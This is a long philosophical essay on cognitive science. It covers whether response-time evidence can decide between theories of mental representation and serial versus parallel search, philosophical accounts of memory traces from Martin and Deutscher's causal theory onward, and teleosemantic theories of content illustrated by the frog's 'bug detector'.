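Buller considers three measures of how hard people find a problem: their errors, their descriptions of their steps, and their response times. The first two have problems that response time may avoid. Errors can't help us choose between theories that predict the same answers, because those theories predict the same wrong answers too. People's descriptions are not much better. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that people often failed to mention things that had influenced their judgments,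 and that people who had only read about the experiments gave the same explanations as the participants. Later writers disputed how far this applies to deliberate reasoning, but even a careful reasoner isn't aware of every elementary step.

Anderson had dealt with response time by assuming that each step in the rival theory takes as long as the matching step in the original. Pylyshyn thought no working psychologist would then treat the two theories as equals, because psychologists prefer a theory that derives the time from the number of operations to one that merely has an equation yielding the right figure. This is a good reason to reject a rival whose speeds someone has set by hand, but it doesn't rule out the shape-and-angle model of the rotated L, which takes longer for a half-turn because it adds 90 twice.

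Buller objects, more fundamentally, that a theory that only lists steps doesn't specify how long they take, because that depends on what physically carries them out. Suppose theory X needs three steps for one problem and five for another, while theory Y needs five for the first and three for the second. People take 300 milliseconds over the first problem and 500 over the second. Both theories can fit these times. X fits if every step takes 100 milliseconds, and Y fits if its steps take 60 milliseconds each in the first problem and about 167 in the second. The times seem to favor X only if steps should take equally long in both problems, and a list of steps doesn't require that.

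Buller concludes that researchers can use response times to choose between such theories only if the brain always carries out each kind of step by the same kind of physical process. Many who explain the mind by computation reject that assumption, because they think different brain processes could carry out the same step on different occasions. His requirement may be too strong, since the comparison only needs steps of one kind to take about the same time on each occasion, and two different brain processes could happen to be equally fast. Still, researchers need a reason to expect similar times, and the list of steps doesn't provide one.

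### What changes with belief

Pylyshyn distinguished the mind's *functional architecture*, its fixed machinery, from the rules and representations a person uses at a given moment. If psychologists knew the architecture, they would know which operations are basic, and so whether turning an array or changing an angle is a single step for people.

To help find it, he proposed a test he called *cognitive penetrability*. A result is cognitively penetrable if it changes with what people believe or want, in a way that makes sense given that belief or goal. Such a result probably reflects people's knowledge, and it is poor evidence about the machinery.

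Pylyshyn, in *Seeing and Visualizing*, asks the reader to imagine dropping a ball from ten feet and then from five. The imagined fall from ten feet takes longer, but gravity doesn't act on mental images. People know that a ball takes longer to fall farther, and they imagine it accordingly. Their mistaken beliefs probably shape what they imagine too. In unpublished studies, Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through holes in it. Their timing showed that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, and heavier rings to fall faster. Real rings accelerate, and at the same rate whatever their weight. Howard measured people's predictions, not their images, but Pylyshyn expects imagined falls to show the same mistakes.

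The same explanation could apply to Kosslyn's map experiment. People were supposed to imagine travelling from one landmark to another, and they knew that longer journeys take longer, so they may have allowed more time for them. Pylyshyn remarks that people can also imagine a ball getting from one place to another without crossing the space between them. If people can skip the points in between when they choose to, the extra time may come from how they understood the task, so it is weak evidence about the format of the image.

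This explanation is weaker when people don't seem to know the answer in advance. For example, a coin spinning on its edge rolls round faster and faster as it topples. Many people can picture this, although mathematicians worked out the reason only recently. Pylyshyn suggests that people may be remembering coins they have seen. That is plausible for coins, but a defender of images could look for something people have never seen and test whether they imagine it correctly.

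Beliefs can also change a result without changing the process that produces it. A Z on its side looks like an N. Someone who takes the shape for a tilted Z will mentally rotate it a quarter-turn before judging it, while someone who takes it for an N won't rotate it, so their response times will differ. The belief has changed how the person uses the rotation process, but the process itself may be fixed.

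If a result stays the same whatever people believe, that is a reason to attribute it to the underlying mechanism, but it doesn't settle the format of the representation. A mechanism that could increase a stored angle only at a fixed rate would be just as unaffected by belief as one that rotated an array. Anderson's argument therefore applies to architectures too, and timing data can't decide between them without further assumptions about how long their basic operations take.

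### Simplicity and efficiency

Anderson thought that parsimony and efficiency might rule out some theories of representation that behaviour could not. They might show whether people have one abstract code or separate codes for visual and verbal information. But he did not think they could show whether a code is a picture or a set of propositions, and he wanted evidence from the brain to decide that.

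It is tempting to dismiss any rival that comes from his recipe as needlessly complicated. Written as $f\circ T\circ f^{-1}$, the new process contains the old one with a translation on either side, so it can hardly be simpler. But the recipe also works in reverse. If we start with the angle model of the L, whose process $T^*$ adds 90, the recipe gives the array model as

$$T=f^{-1}\circ T^*\circ f,$$

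which means converting the array to an angle, adding 90 and converting back. Now the array model is the one with superfluous steps. Whichever theory comes first looks simpler, and the formula gives no clue as to whether the other theory has a shortcut. Here both do, since the array model can move the cells directly and the angle model can simply add 90.

A fair comparison has to consider everything each theory must explain. For the L alone, adding 90 is about as simple as a process can be. But a grid of three rows and three columns can hold $2^9=512$ different patterns of black and white, and the rule for moving cells rotates all of them correctly. If rotations of a pattern count as the same shape, there are 140 shapes, so a code made up of a shape's name and an angle needs 140 names and a way to recognise each shape. It also needs exceptions for shapes such as a plus sign, which looks the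 same after every quarter-turn, so its angle has to stay at 0 while the angle of an L goes up by 90.

Hayes-Roth objected that Anderson wrongly treated propositional descriptions as parsimonious models, and this example shows how a short description can leave a lot of processing unstated. But it doesn't show that pictures are simpler in general, because a propositional code that describes lines and points, as Anderson's did for the letter R, could cover many shapes without naming each one.

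Efficiency is just as hard to judge from outside. *On the Forms of Mental Representation* describes three ways of finding out whether two lines cross: proving a theorem, solving a pair of equations, or drawing the lines and looking. Pylyshyn has a similar puzzle. A rectangle has a diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, and a second line runs from the bottom left corner to the middle of the right-hand side. Does the second line cross the diagonal above or below the diagonal's midpoint? If the rectangle is a square with sides of length 1 and its bottom left corner is at (0, 0), the lines are $y=1-x$ and $y=x/2$. They meet at a height of 1/3, which is below the diagonal's midpoint at 1/2. Most people would find it easier to sketch the lines, while a computer can solve the equations much more easily than it can find a crossing in a photograph. As with the map and the chart of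 distances, the better method depends on which operations the system can do easily, and for the brain that depends on its architecture.

Buller also warns against assuming that the brain uses the most efficient method. He cites a 1966 experiment in which the psychologist Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and, two seconds later, a single digit. They had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer when the list was longer, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. People seem to have gone through the whole list even after finding the digit, which looks inefficient.

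Comparing every digit before checking for a match may not be wasteful. Suppose that comparing two digits takes 40 milliseconds, and that checking whether any comparison has produced a match takes 200. Someone who compares all six digits and then checks once needs 440 milliseconds, while someone who checks after every comparison needs 720 for the first three digits alone. Buller's warning still stands, because nobody can call either method wasteful without knowing how long the operations take.

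### One at a time or all at once

Buller accepts Sternberg's inference that people checked the digits one at a time, because otherwise a longer list should not take longer. In the early 1970s the mathematical psychologist James Townsend showed that this inference is invalid. The problem has the same structure as Anderson's, although it concerns the order of processing rather than the format of what people store. Psychologists later found experiments that help to resolve the question of order.

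Suppose comparing one digit takes 40 milliseconds of a person's full attention. Comparing six digits one after another then takes 240 milliseconds. Comparing all six at once, with a sixth of the person's attention on each, also takes 240 milliseconds, because each comparison takes six times as long. Either way, every digit added to the list adds 40 milliseconds to the search.

The two can match in the whole spread of response times as well as the average. In the serial search, let each comparison finish at random, at a constant rate $v$. In the parallel search, whenever $k$ digits remain, let each finish at the rate $v/k$, so that the remaining digits share out the attention again each time one is done. The rate at which some digit finishes is then

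$$k\times\frac{v}{k}=v,$$

exactly as in the serial search. This is true with six digits left, with five, and so on down to one, so the two searches predict the same distribution of finishing times for a list of any length.

Varying the length of the list will not separate these theories, but varying the difficulty of the individual items can. Townsend and Georgie Nozawa analysed designs of this kind in 1995. Take two dots of light, each of which can be bright or dim, which gives four combinations. In one task people press a button once they have detected both dots, and in another they press it as soon as they have detected either. The important quantity is the contrast

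$$C=RT_{\text{dim,dim}}-RT_{\text{dim,bright}}-RT_{\text{bright,dim}}+RT_{\text{bright,bright}},$$

where $RT$ is the average response time. If dimming one dot costs the same amount of time whether the other is bright or dim, $C$ is zero. The table gives the predictions in milliseconds if a person takes 100 to detect a bright dot and 150 to detect a dim one.

| How the person detects the dots | Both bright | One dim | Both dim | $C$ |
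|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, needing both | 200 | 250 | 300 | 0 |
| Together, needing both | 100 | 150 | 150 | −50 |
| In turn, needing only one | 100 | 125 | 150 | 0 |
| Together, needing only one | 100 | 100 | 150 | +50 |

When people process the dots one at a time, the delays add up. (The figure of 125 is an average, assuming they start with the dim dot half the time.) When they process the dots together and need both, the delay from a second dim dot overlaps with the delay from the first, so $C$ is negative. When they process them together but need only one, a single bright dot is enough for a fast response, so dimming slows them only if both dots are dim, and $C$ is positive.

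Serial search gives a $C$ of zero in both tasks, but the full spread of response times can show whether people stop early, which is what Sternberg wanted to know. We replace the average times in the formula with the proportion of trials still unfinished at a given moment. If people check both dots, then at 220 milliseconds only the trials with two bright dots have finished, and the formula gives $1-1-1+0=-1$. At 275 milliseconds only the trials with two dim dots are unfinished, and it gives $1-0-0+0=1$. If people stop at the first dot they detect, the formula gives zero at every moment.

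The parallel search that shares out attention is a harder case. Suppose a person needs both dots and gives half their attention to each. They detect a bright dot after 200 milliseconds, having done 100 milliseconds' worth of work on the dim one. They then give the dim dot their full attention and finish it in another 50. The total is 250, the same as for serial search, and the other combinations match as well, so this search still mimics serial search in the task that requires both dots. In the task that requires only one, the person never moves their attention, so they take 200 milliseconds if either dot is bright and 300 if both are dim. This gives a $C$ of +100, whereas serial search gives zero.

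A defender of serial search can still object that the table assumes people who process the dots one at a time choose where to start without regard to brightness. If they always started with the brighter dot, they would take 100, 100 and 150 milliseconds in the task that requires detecting only one dot, exactly like people who process both dots together. But they would need to know which dot is brighter before detecting either, and experimenters can look for evidence of that separately.

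## Memory traces: when a remnant of experience is a representation

The disputes over mental images and stored categories were mainly about format, and both sides assumed that people keep something that represents what they have seen. But a car accident may leave a man with a scar, a fear of motorways and the ability to describe the crash. Even the scar can affect what he says about the accident, since he could infer from it that something hit him. Yet it doesn't seem to represent the accident in the way that whatever lets him describe the crash from memory does.

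A *memory trace* is a lasting internal change that a past experience causes and that later contributes to remembering it. Philosophers disagree about whether remembering requires traces, and about what would make a trace represent the experience rather than just result from it, as a scar results from an injury.

### The painter, and the man who was told

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out the *causal theory of memory* in their 1966 paper *Remembering*. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, quote its three conditions for remembering something public, such as a car accident. The person must now represent it, within certain limits of accuracy, and must have observed it. The person's experience of it must also have helped to produce a state, or a series of states, that finally helps to produce the present representation. Martin and Deutscher used "representing"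 to mean something a person does, such as talking, painting or forming a mental image.

The third condition was the controversial one. *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (De Brigard, 2020) retells one of Martin and Deutscher's main arguments for it, the case of a painter who is asked for an imaginary landscape. His parents recognise the view from a house where the family lived many years before. The painter does not remember living there and says he made the scene up. Martin and Deutscher thought he was still remembering it, because the only reasonable explanation of his painting that precise view is that he once saw it.

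De Brigard points out that this does not work as a deductive proof. If it starts from the premise that people remember an event only when their experience of it helped cause the recall, it assumes its conclusion. He reads it as an inference to the best explanation. The painter is clearly remembering, and his having seen the view explains this better than any alternative, so a causal link is probably part of remembering. A critic can still deny that the painter is remembering. Michaelian and Robins (2018), in *Beyond the Causal Theory?*, describe Dorothea Debus's proposal that a genuine memory must be something the person is inclined to consider when judging what happened. The painter isn't inclined to do that, so on her view he draws on the past without remembering it.

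Martin and Deutscher used another case to show that a causal link is also not enough for remembering. Kent has an accident and tells his friend Gray about it. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray then tells Kent everything he had heard, so Kent can describe the first accident again. Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, adds that Kent later forgets this conversation and believes he is remembering. Kent was there, his description is accurate, and the accident is one of its causes, because without the accident he would have had nothing to tell Gray. But he has *relearned* what happened from Gray, much as a stranger could have learned it.

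Martin and Deutscher therefore tightened the third condition. The state that the experience produced in the person must itself contribute when he describes the experience. Kent's second accident destroyed that state, and the one he now uses came from listening to Gray. They called a cause "operative" if it contributes to a result, even if the same result would have happened without it. If Kent had kept his memory and also written a diary, his memory would be operative whenever he described the accident from memory, even though he could have used the diary instead.

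Martin and Deutscher did not want to rule out reminders. Sutton and Windhorst quote an elderly couple trying to name two shows they saw on their honeymoon about 50 years earlier. One has forgotten a title but recalls that John Hanson was in the show, and the other then comes up with "Desert Song". This is *prompting*, and the old experience still helps produce the answer. According to Michaelian and Robins, Martin and Deutscher allowed even extensive prompting, so the amount of help does not distinguish prompting from relearning. Two men could hear the same account from Gray and repeat it in the same words, though only one of them is remembering. Deutscher later described a version of Kent who begins to recall the past as he relates what Gray has told him, and who feels on the verge of recalling much more. That feeling may be a good sign of remembering, but it can't be the test, since people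 can also seem to remember events that never happened.

Martin and Deutscher also rejected the explanation that Kent fails to remember because the causal chain left his body and passed through Gray. In one of their examples, a student who can't remember his chemistry inscribes the formulae on his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during the examination. The chain never leaves his body, but he remembers only what he wrote on his palm. In another example, creatures receive a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. When connected to the box, they remember as people do, without putting questions to it. Where the trace is located therefore matters less than how it contributes to remembering.

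### Why the trace had to resemble the event

Someone can meet even the tightened condition without remembering. In Michaelian and Robins's version of one such case, Roger goes to a magic show, where a hypnotist makes him highly suggestible, with a lasting effect that others can trigger again. Later his friend Lane puts him into this state and tells him about the show, and Roger accepts every word. The show produced the suggestibility that is at work when he describes the show, so he meets the condition. Yet he isn't remembering, because he would have accepted Lane's account just as readily if Lane had described a circus.

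Martin and Deutscher needed to separate what Roger has kept about the show from everything else the show did to him. They required the trace to be a *structural analogue* of the thing remembered, to the extent that the person can represent that thing accurately. The usual comparison is with the grooves of a gramophone record, which vary as the music varies. Sutton and Windhorst argue that the requirement is quite modest, since the trace only needs at least as many features as there are details the person can relate. If Roger can report that the magician was tall, wore a red cape and sawed a box in half, the trace needs a feature for each detail. His suggestibility has no such features, since it would be the same whatever colour the cape was. Deutscher (2017), in *Memory*, keeps this idea and adds that the match need not be perfect. People remember only those aspects of an event of which they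 retain an analogue, and they imagine or infer the rest.

The scar fails this test for the same reason the suggestibility does. It may show how hard the windscreen hit, but no part of it corresponds to the rain or the colour of the other car.

### A demand or a discovery?

The philosopher Norman Malcolm thought remembering did not require memory traces. In 1963 he denied that remembering implies anything about causes. In a 1975 lecture, *Memory as Direct Awareness of the Past*, he followed what he called the "representative theory of memory" through Aristotle, William James and Bertrand Russell, who all thought that remembering involves some inner picture or copy. By 1977 he had accepted that talk of memory is causal in a sense, but he still saw no need for traces.

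Malcolm gave the example of a man who reports that a boat capsized last week. When a listener asks how he knows, he answers that he saw it happen. This answer gives a cause and is a good explanation. It would be odd for the listener to then ask whether he was sure that a causal process had been going on inside him all week. Malcolm concluded that people can explain remembering by a past experience without implying that anything connected the two in between.

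Martin and Deutscher had argued from causes to traces by assuming that a cause can't act across a gap in time. If seeing the boat on Monday causes a report on Friday, something must have carried the effect through the days between. *An argument for the logical notion of a memory trace* (D. A. Rosen, 1975) turns this into an explicit deduction, which includes the premise that causes and effects are connected without gaps. Russell had rejected that premise for memory in 1921. The physiological evidence for traces was poor, so he proposed *mnemic causation*, in which a past experience causes a later recollection with nothing in between.

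*Russell on Mnemic Causation* (Bernecker 2001) shows that the premise Russell denies, that causation has no gaps in time, is hard to defend, even if his own idea sounds like magic. Suppose an elbow knocks a cup off a table. Before the cup lands, something could still prevent it from breaking, such as gravity disappearing, so on Russell's reasoning the real cause must come immediately before the breakage. But if time is continuous, no moment comes immediately before another, because there are always more moments in between. Anyone who insists on causation without gaps must therefore also argue that time comes in discrete steps. Bernecker still believes in traces, but he defends them as theoretical constructs that explain features of memory, not as something causation requires.

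In *Traces of Things Past*, John Heil (1978) argues that trace theories of memory are philosophical, though they look like empirical hypotheses, and he wonders why psychologists insist that every empirical theory of memory must include traces. Martin and Deutscher would have accepted part of this, since their conclusion stresses the "partly theoretical nature of our commonplace notion of remembering" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). They thought that anyone who talks about remembering is already committed to some kind of trace. Malcolm and Heil deny that this commitment is evidence that brains contain traces.

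The sceptics also argued that structure can't make a trace stand for its cause. According to Sutton and Windhorst, Malcolm and Heil both objected to the idea that a trace and an event share a structure, and Bernecker later revived the objection. A shared structure seems to require that the event and the trace each divide into parts in one natural way, and neither does. Suppose Roger's trace has five parts and somebody lists five features of the magic show. There are $5!=120$ ways of pairing the parts with the features, and nothing in the trace shows which pairing is correct. Somebody else could list five different features of the same show, or five features of a circus. The adding machine raised the same problem, since its states could stand for numbers or for their doubles.

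Requiring that the show *caused* the trace rules out the circus, provided Roger never went to one, but the account is still incomplete. The light from the stage and Roger's decision to buy a ticket also caused the trace, and that doesn't make the trace a memory of either.

Sutton and Windhorst reply that Martin and Deutscher never believed in one natural structure. Martin and Deutscher doubted that the idea of *all* the features of a thing even made sense, and asked only for enough features to match what a person can recount. This answers the charge but still leaves 120 pairings. A more promising reply, which follows Robins (2016) in *Representing the past*, separates the question of how any mental representation gets its meaning from the question of what distinguishes memory traces from other mental representations. Robins thinks Martin and Deutscher conflated the two. Michaelian and Robins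 therefore drop the structural analogue and keep only the requirement that each trace be a distinct state with its own content. This separation is sensible, but the causal theory then depends on general theories of content for its notion of content, and if those theories fail, the sceptic is right that a trace is only an effect.

### Why one witness forgets

De Brigard accepts that "I saw it happen" may be a good enough explanation when somebody remembers successfully, but he replies to Malcolm that people also want to know why memory fails. This reply does not depend on whether causes can act at a distance.

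Suppose you and Mary stood side by side and watched the boat capsize. You both had a clear view and your eyesight is about the same, yet only you remember it. The event itself can't explain the difference, because you both saw it. Perhaps Mary wasn't paying attention, someone gave her a drug that causes amnesia immediately afterwards, or she later suffered damage to her medial temporal lobes. Every such explanation refers to something that happened in one of you and not in the other, during or after the event. The same is true if Mary remembers a detail you don't, such as a red fender on the starboard side.

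De Brigard compares this with two people who swallow cyanide, only one of whom dies. The poison explains the death well enough until someone asks why the other person survived. The survivor may have had more of a substance in her blood that binds cyanide. Doctors can also save a victim by giving her nitrites after she has swallowed the poison, so there must be a process between the swallowing and the death that nitrites can interfere with. Following the philosopher James Woodward, De Brigard takes causal explanations to identify what someone could change to change the result. A memory trace is part of what someone could change between the boat's capsizing and Mary's attempt to recall it.

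His example of inattention shows only that Mary's experience was different at the time, which someone who believes in mnemic causation could accept. The drug and the brain damage come later, and their effects are much harder to explain without a state that persists. Even these examples don't show that Mary had a trace of *this* event, since damage that took away her speech would also stop her from describing the boat. The best evidence for a specific trace would be a specific loss, in which someone can still recall the boat but no longer the fender.

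Malcolm took the idea of a trace to include three conditions: something caused by the experience goes on to cause the recall, the trace keeps the content of the experience unchanged, and the trace shares the structure of what the person remembers. If the reply succeeds, it establishes only the first, which De Brigard says is his main concern. Malcolm could therefore admit that seeing a boat capsize leaves a lasting change in the brain and still refuse to call that change a representation of a boat.

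### Five accounts of the trace

Three questions help to compare the rival accounts. Does the trace have content of its own, or does content appear only when someone recalls the event? Does it pick out a single event? Can the trace itself misrepresent that event, as any representation must be able to do?

| What the trace is | Content of its own? | One event? | Can it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
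| An analogue of the event | Yes | Yes, the one that produced it | Not clearly |
| A pattern of connections shared with other memories | Only implicitly | Doubtful | Only if it is about one event |
| A reusable prop | Yes, but general | No | About a kind of thing, not about an occasion |
| A causal link without content | No | Yes | No |
| A file with a pointer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Martin and Deutscher's structural analogue has to match the event only so far as the person can represent the event accurately, so it doesn't explain the parts that the person gets wrong. Sutton and Windhorst suggest that a causal theorist would attribute these errors to interference from the traces of other experiences. But interference can also make a memory more accurate. Suppose a woman sees a crash in poor light and remembers a green car as blue. Someone she trusts tells her that it was green, and she eventually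 remembers it as green. The false detail came from her experience of the crash and the true one from what she was told, so by Martin and Deutscher's conditions the true one doesn't count as remembering.

A defender could say that the trace is an analogue of her *experience*, in which the car did look blue. The trace would then preserve her perceptual error and be wrong about the car. This repair is natural, but it changes what the trace has to resemble.

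#### Blended traces

Many philosophers have given up the idea that each memory has its own separate record. Michaelian and Robins describe John Sutton's alternative, in which memories blend in a network that connects items according to how often they occur together. Michaelian and Sven Bernecker both defended causal theories with distributed traces of this kind. Bernecker's 2001 paper gives some of the reasons for the view's appeal. Brain damage often makes memory gradually worse without deleting one item at a time, and part of a memory usually brings back the rest. People also make slips that suggest overlapping traces, such as undressing completely after going upstairs to change a T-shirt for a pullover.

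Blending memories can lose information about which events happened. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a small network with one unit each for a cake, a magician and a garden. Each party they attend adds 1 to the strength of the connection between any two of these that occur together. Anna goes to three parties. The first has a cake and a magician, the second a cake and a garden, and the third a magician and a garden. Ben goes to a single party that has all three. Every connection in both networks now has a strength of 1, so the thought of a cake will bring back a magician and a garden for both of them, even though only Ben has been to a party with all three.

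If the network also counted how often each item occurred, it would distinguish the two histories, since each item occurs twice for Anna and once for Ben. But if Ben then went to three more parties, one with only a cake, one with only a magician and one with only a garden, his counts and connections would all be the same as Anna's.

Robins argues that distributed traces are incompatible with the causal theory because they "do not have individually distinguishable causal histories" (quoted in Langland-Hassan). The causal theory needs such histories to distinguish remembering from relearning. If Kent's accident strengthened the connections between rain, a lorry and a bridge, Gray's story strengthens the same ones, and we can't tell from their final strengths how much each contributed.

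One might answer that there is still a fact about what happened, even if the network doesn't record it, since someone who had followed Anna's and Ben's networks from the beginning would know which was which. This is a reasonable answer to a worry about detecting the history, but it doesn't settle which party the person remembers. Many parties helped shape each connection, so a recollection has causal links to all of them, and the causal theory gives no reason to choose one. Michaelian and Robins report that Bernecker treats traces as distributed only in their physical implementation, while distinct contents pass from experience to recall at the psychological level. He would then need to explain how those contents stay separate when the same connections carry all of them.

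#### Props for building a scene

Langland-Hassan accepts that a single trace can derive from many events and help people remember many events. He contrasts a recording, which replays one event, with stage props, which a theatre can reuse in any number of scenes. Someone might use the same kitchen props to recall yesterday's breakfast as to recall any other breakfast.

His main argument is based on cases where repeating an experience makes someone forget the individual occasions. He made saag paneer only once, six months ago, and remembers it well. He first made steel-cut oatmeal three months ago and has made it about once a week since. He can picture making it in detail, but he can no longer remember the first time. He is confident he would remember it if he had never made oatmeal again. Similarly, someone who has seen *The Godfather* fifteen times knows the film far better than someone who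 has seen it once, but may not remember any particular viewing.

Suppose someone watches a film fifteen times and each viewing leaves its own recording in the brain. The recordings would probably be too similar to tell apart, and Langland-Hassan thinks it would be absurdly inefficient for the brain to keep fifteen of them when one would do as well. But each new recording can't simply erase the last, because then people would know the film no better after the fifteenth viewing than after the first.

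The charge of inefficiency isn't decisive. Hintzman's MINERVA 2 computes summaries from separate records. A memory that worked this way would get better at representing the film with each viewing and worse at isolating any one viewing, which is the pattern Langland-Hassan describes. The separate records would all be useful, because the summary comes from them. Langland-Hassan would still be partly right, though, since the content the person retrieves would come from many events.

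If props don't determine which event a person remembers, something else must. Michaelian came to think that remembering an event requires no causal link to it. On his *simulation theory*, to remember is to imagine an episode from one's own past using a reliable system, and he accepts that relearning can count as remembering. Langland-Hassan objects that people would then remember far more than they think they do. His exercise log might show that he went out 459 days ago in the running shoes he still owns. He could then use his familiar props to picture himself tying those shoes that day, and on Michaelian's theory he would apparently be remembering it.

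Langland-Hassan wants to keep a causal link, and he gives an ordinary case where there plainly is one. An hour after a visit to the grocery store, you can report what you did there, and if you hadn't gone, you wouldn't now seem to remember going. Yet you already had almost all the props from earlier visits. To explain this, he treats remembering as a process rather like inference, which combines props with other information and cues. Today's visit can then affect what you recall without leaving a complete recording of itself. This kind of causal theory needs a further condition to settle which event a person is remembering, and he mentions the person's intentions as one candidate.

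On this view, a prop can represent a kitchen and misrepresent where the stove is, but it misrepresents Tuesday's breakfast only when someone uses it to remember Tuesday.

#### Links without content

Markus Werning, by contrast, proposes traces that Langland-Hassan describes as non-representational, although each still provides a distinct causal path from one experience to its recall. The trace connects the person to the event, and the content arises when the person reconstructs the scene. Michaelian and Robins describe a related proposal by Denis Perrin, in which seeing something is already a process of construction, and constructing a scene once makes it easier to construct again. The experience changes this process but leaves no stored content.

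These accounts don't have to explain what gives a trace its content, but they reopen the problem of the hypnotised man. Martin and Deutscher introduced the structural analogue to explain why Roger's suggestibility wasn't a memory of the show. If traces have no content either, then his suggestibility and his trace are both contentless states that the show produced and that help him to describe it. The right distinction seems to be that the trace varies with the details of the show, and Roger's description varies with the trace. Had the magician worn a blue cape, the trace would have been different and Roger would have described a blue cape, while his suggestibility would have been the same. But this makes the trace like the rings of a tree, which carry information but can't be mistaken, so the trace would be a source of information about the show and not a representation of it.

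#### Files

The last account builds in the possibility of error. Neuroscientists call a memory trace in the brain an *engram*, and Andonovski, in *Engrams as Mental Files*, argues that engrams work like the "mental files" that some philosophers use to explain how people think about particular things. A file is about whatever it originated from, through perception or some other channel of information, rather than whatever best fits its contents. Someone's file on a woman she has met is still about that woman even if it is full of falsehoods.

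In Andonovski's hypothesis, the file for an event has two parts. A stable index in the hippocampus acts as a pointer that determines which event the person is remembering, and a pattern spread across the cortex represents the event's details. The woman who saw the crash has a file that originated in that crash, so the file is wrong about the crash when it contains the detail that the car was blue, and it will still be about the same crash if the detail later changes to green. But if the second accident destroyed Kent's original file, then what Gray tells him goes into a new file that originates in testimony, however closely its contents match the old one.

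This is the only one of the five accounts that clearly passes all three tests, but it assumes that brains keep a separate, stable index for each event. Andonovski presents the account as a hypothesis, since that assumption has to be tested by experiments on engrams. Repeated events make the assumption harder to apply. A man who has made oatmeal fifteen times may have fifteen files that he can't tell apart, or one file that no single morning produced, in which case its pointer doesn't pick out an event.

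The sceptics' question about causes also applies to the pointer. The file on the crash originated equally in the crash, in the light that reached the woman's eyes, and in her experience of seeing a blue car. It is wrong about the colour if it is about the crash, but right if it is about her experience.

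## What gives an internal state its content

A theory of content should explain what would make the woman's memory a memory of the crash itself, or only of her experience of it. Philosophers often test such theories on a much simpler case, a cell in a frog's visual system that fires when something small and dark moves past, making the frog snap at it. Does the cell's firing stand for a fly, for food, or only for something small, dark and moving?

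The example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959), which describes recordings from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves. The researchers placed each frog in front of a metal hemisphere and used magnets to move objects around its inner surface. One type of fibre responded to small dark objects with a curved edge or a corner, but not to the straight edge of a larger shape or to changes in overall lighting. The fibre didn't respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

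Lettvin and colleagues named these fibres "convexity detectors", but they were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". One name describes a shape and the other an animal. The frog's behaviour fits both, because it will leap at any small object that moves like an insect and will starve among insects that keep still. (The frogs lay still during the experiment, so the recordings don't show that these fibres trigger the snap. The philosophical puzzle only requires that some state in the frog does.)

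### Causes and information

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the crudest causal theory is that a state represents whatever always causes it. Suppose only flies have ever set off the cell, until an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past the frog and the cell fires. On this theory the cell represents "a fly or a pellet", so the frog was right about the pellet. The same reasoning rules out every other mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

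In 1981 Fred Dretske proposed a theory based on information. A state $R$ *indicates* a condition $C$ if $C$ holds and

$$P(C\mid R)=1,$$

which means that, under normal background conditions, $R$ never occurs without $C$. Suppose the frog's cell fires 100 times in a day, 90 times at flies, 6 times at other edible insects and 4 times at drifting seeds. When it fires, the probability that there is a fly is 0.90, the probability that there is an edible insect is 0.96, and the probability that there is something small, dark and moving is 1. Only the last meets Dretske's standard. Lowering the standard to 0.95 would let in edible insects, but it wouldn't give us a reason to prefer them. A broad description is always at least as probable as a narrower one that falls under it, so choosing the most probable content means choosing the one that leaves the frog least room for error.

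Indication can never be mistaken, since a state can't indicate a fly when there isn't one. To allow for mistakes, Dretske suggested in 1986 that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge that sticks still has the function of indicating how much fuel is in the tank. In animals, learning can supply the function. As Stephen Stich summarises the idea, conditioning links an internal state to a movement because the state indicates some condition, and indicating that condition then becomes the state's function.

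Dretske noticed that functions can be ambiguous too. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the mud with little oxygen that they need. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. Their internal magnets have misrepresented the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate mud without oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions, because they found the mud by following the field.

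The frog finds insects by the patterns of light they cast on its retina, so its cell could equally have the function of indicating those patterns. Dretske replied that a creature's internal states have definite content only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. A person can learn to recognise a dog by its bark, its smell or its paw prints, and no fixed list of light patterns and sounds will cover every way of recognising one. But if error requires this ability to learn, a frog with an inborn way of seeing flies could never be mistaken about one. In 1988 Dretske apparently stopped requiring this ability for content in general.

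### What the state was selected for

Once Dretske appealed to functions, his theory became a form of *teleosemantics*, the family of theories in which a state's content depends on what the state was selected or trained to do. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping, so pumping is its function. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't pump. Similarly, a state might have the function of occurring when food is near, but sometimes occur when it isn't.

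Ruth Millikan argues that a state's content depends on the system that uses it. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue uses it. This mechanism helped the frog's ancestors survive by getting them food. For it to do so in the usual way, food had to be in front of the frog when the signal occurred, so on her account the signal represents food at that place and time. A frog that snaps at a pellet is therefore mistaken. The signal doesn't represent patterns of light, because light on the retina doesn't feed the frog. The signal also doesn't have to be fully reliable, as long as food was there often enough for frogs to benefit.

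Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same reasoning to monkeys' alarm calls. Monkeys run into the trees when they hear one call, which helps them escape a leopard. They look up when they hear another, which helps against an eagle, and down when they hear a third, which helps against a snake. Each call represents the danger that would make the response appropriate.

Karen Neander looks at the system that *produces* the signal. The frog's visual system evolved to respond to certain visible features. It can't have evolved to respond to how nutritious something is, because it has never been able to detect that. She concludes that the signal represents something small, dark and moving. She rules out the light on the retina because evolution favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object. Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*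 that Neander's theory covers only low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts. It therefore doesn't have to explain how we can think about tomorrow when tomorrow can't cause our thoughts.

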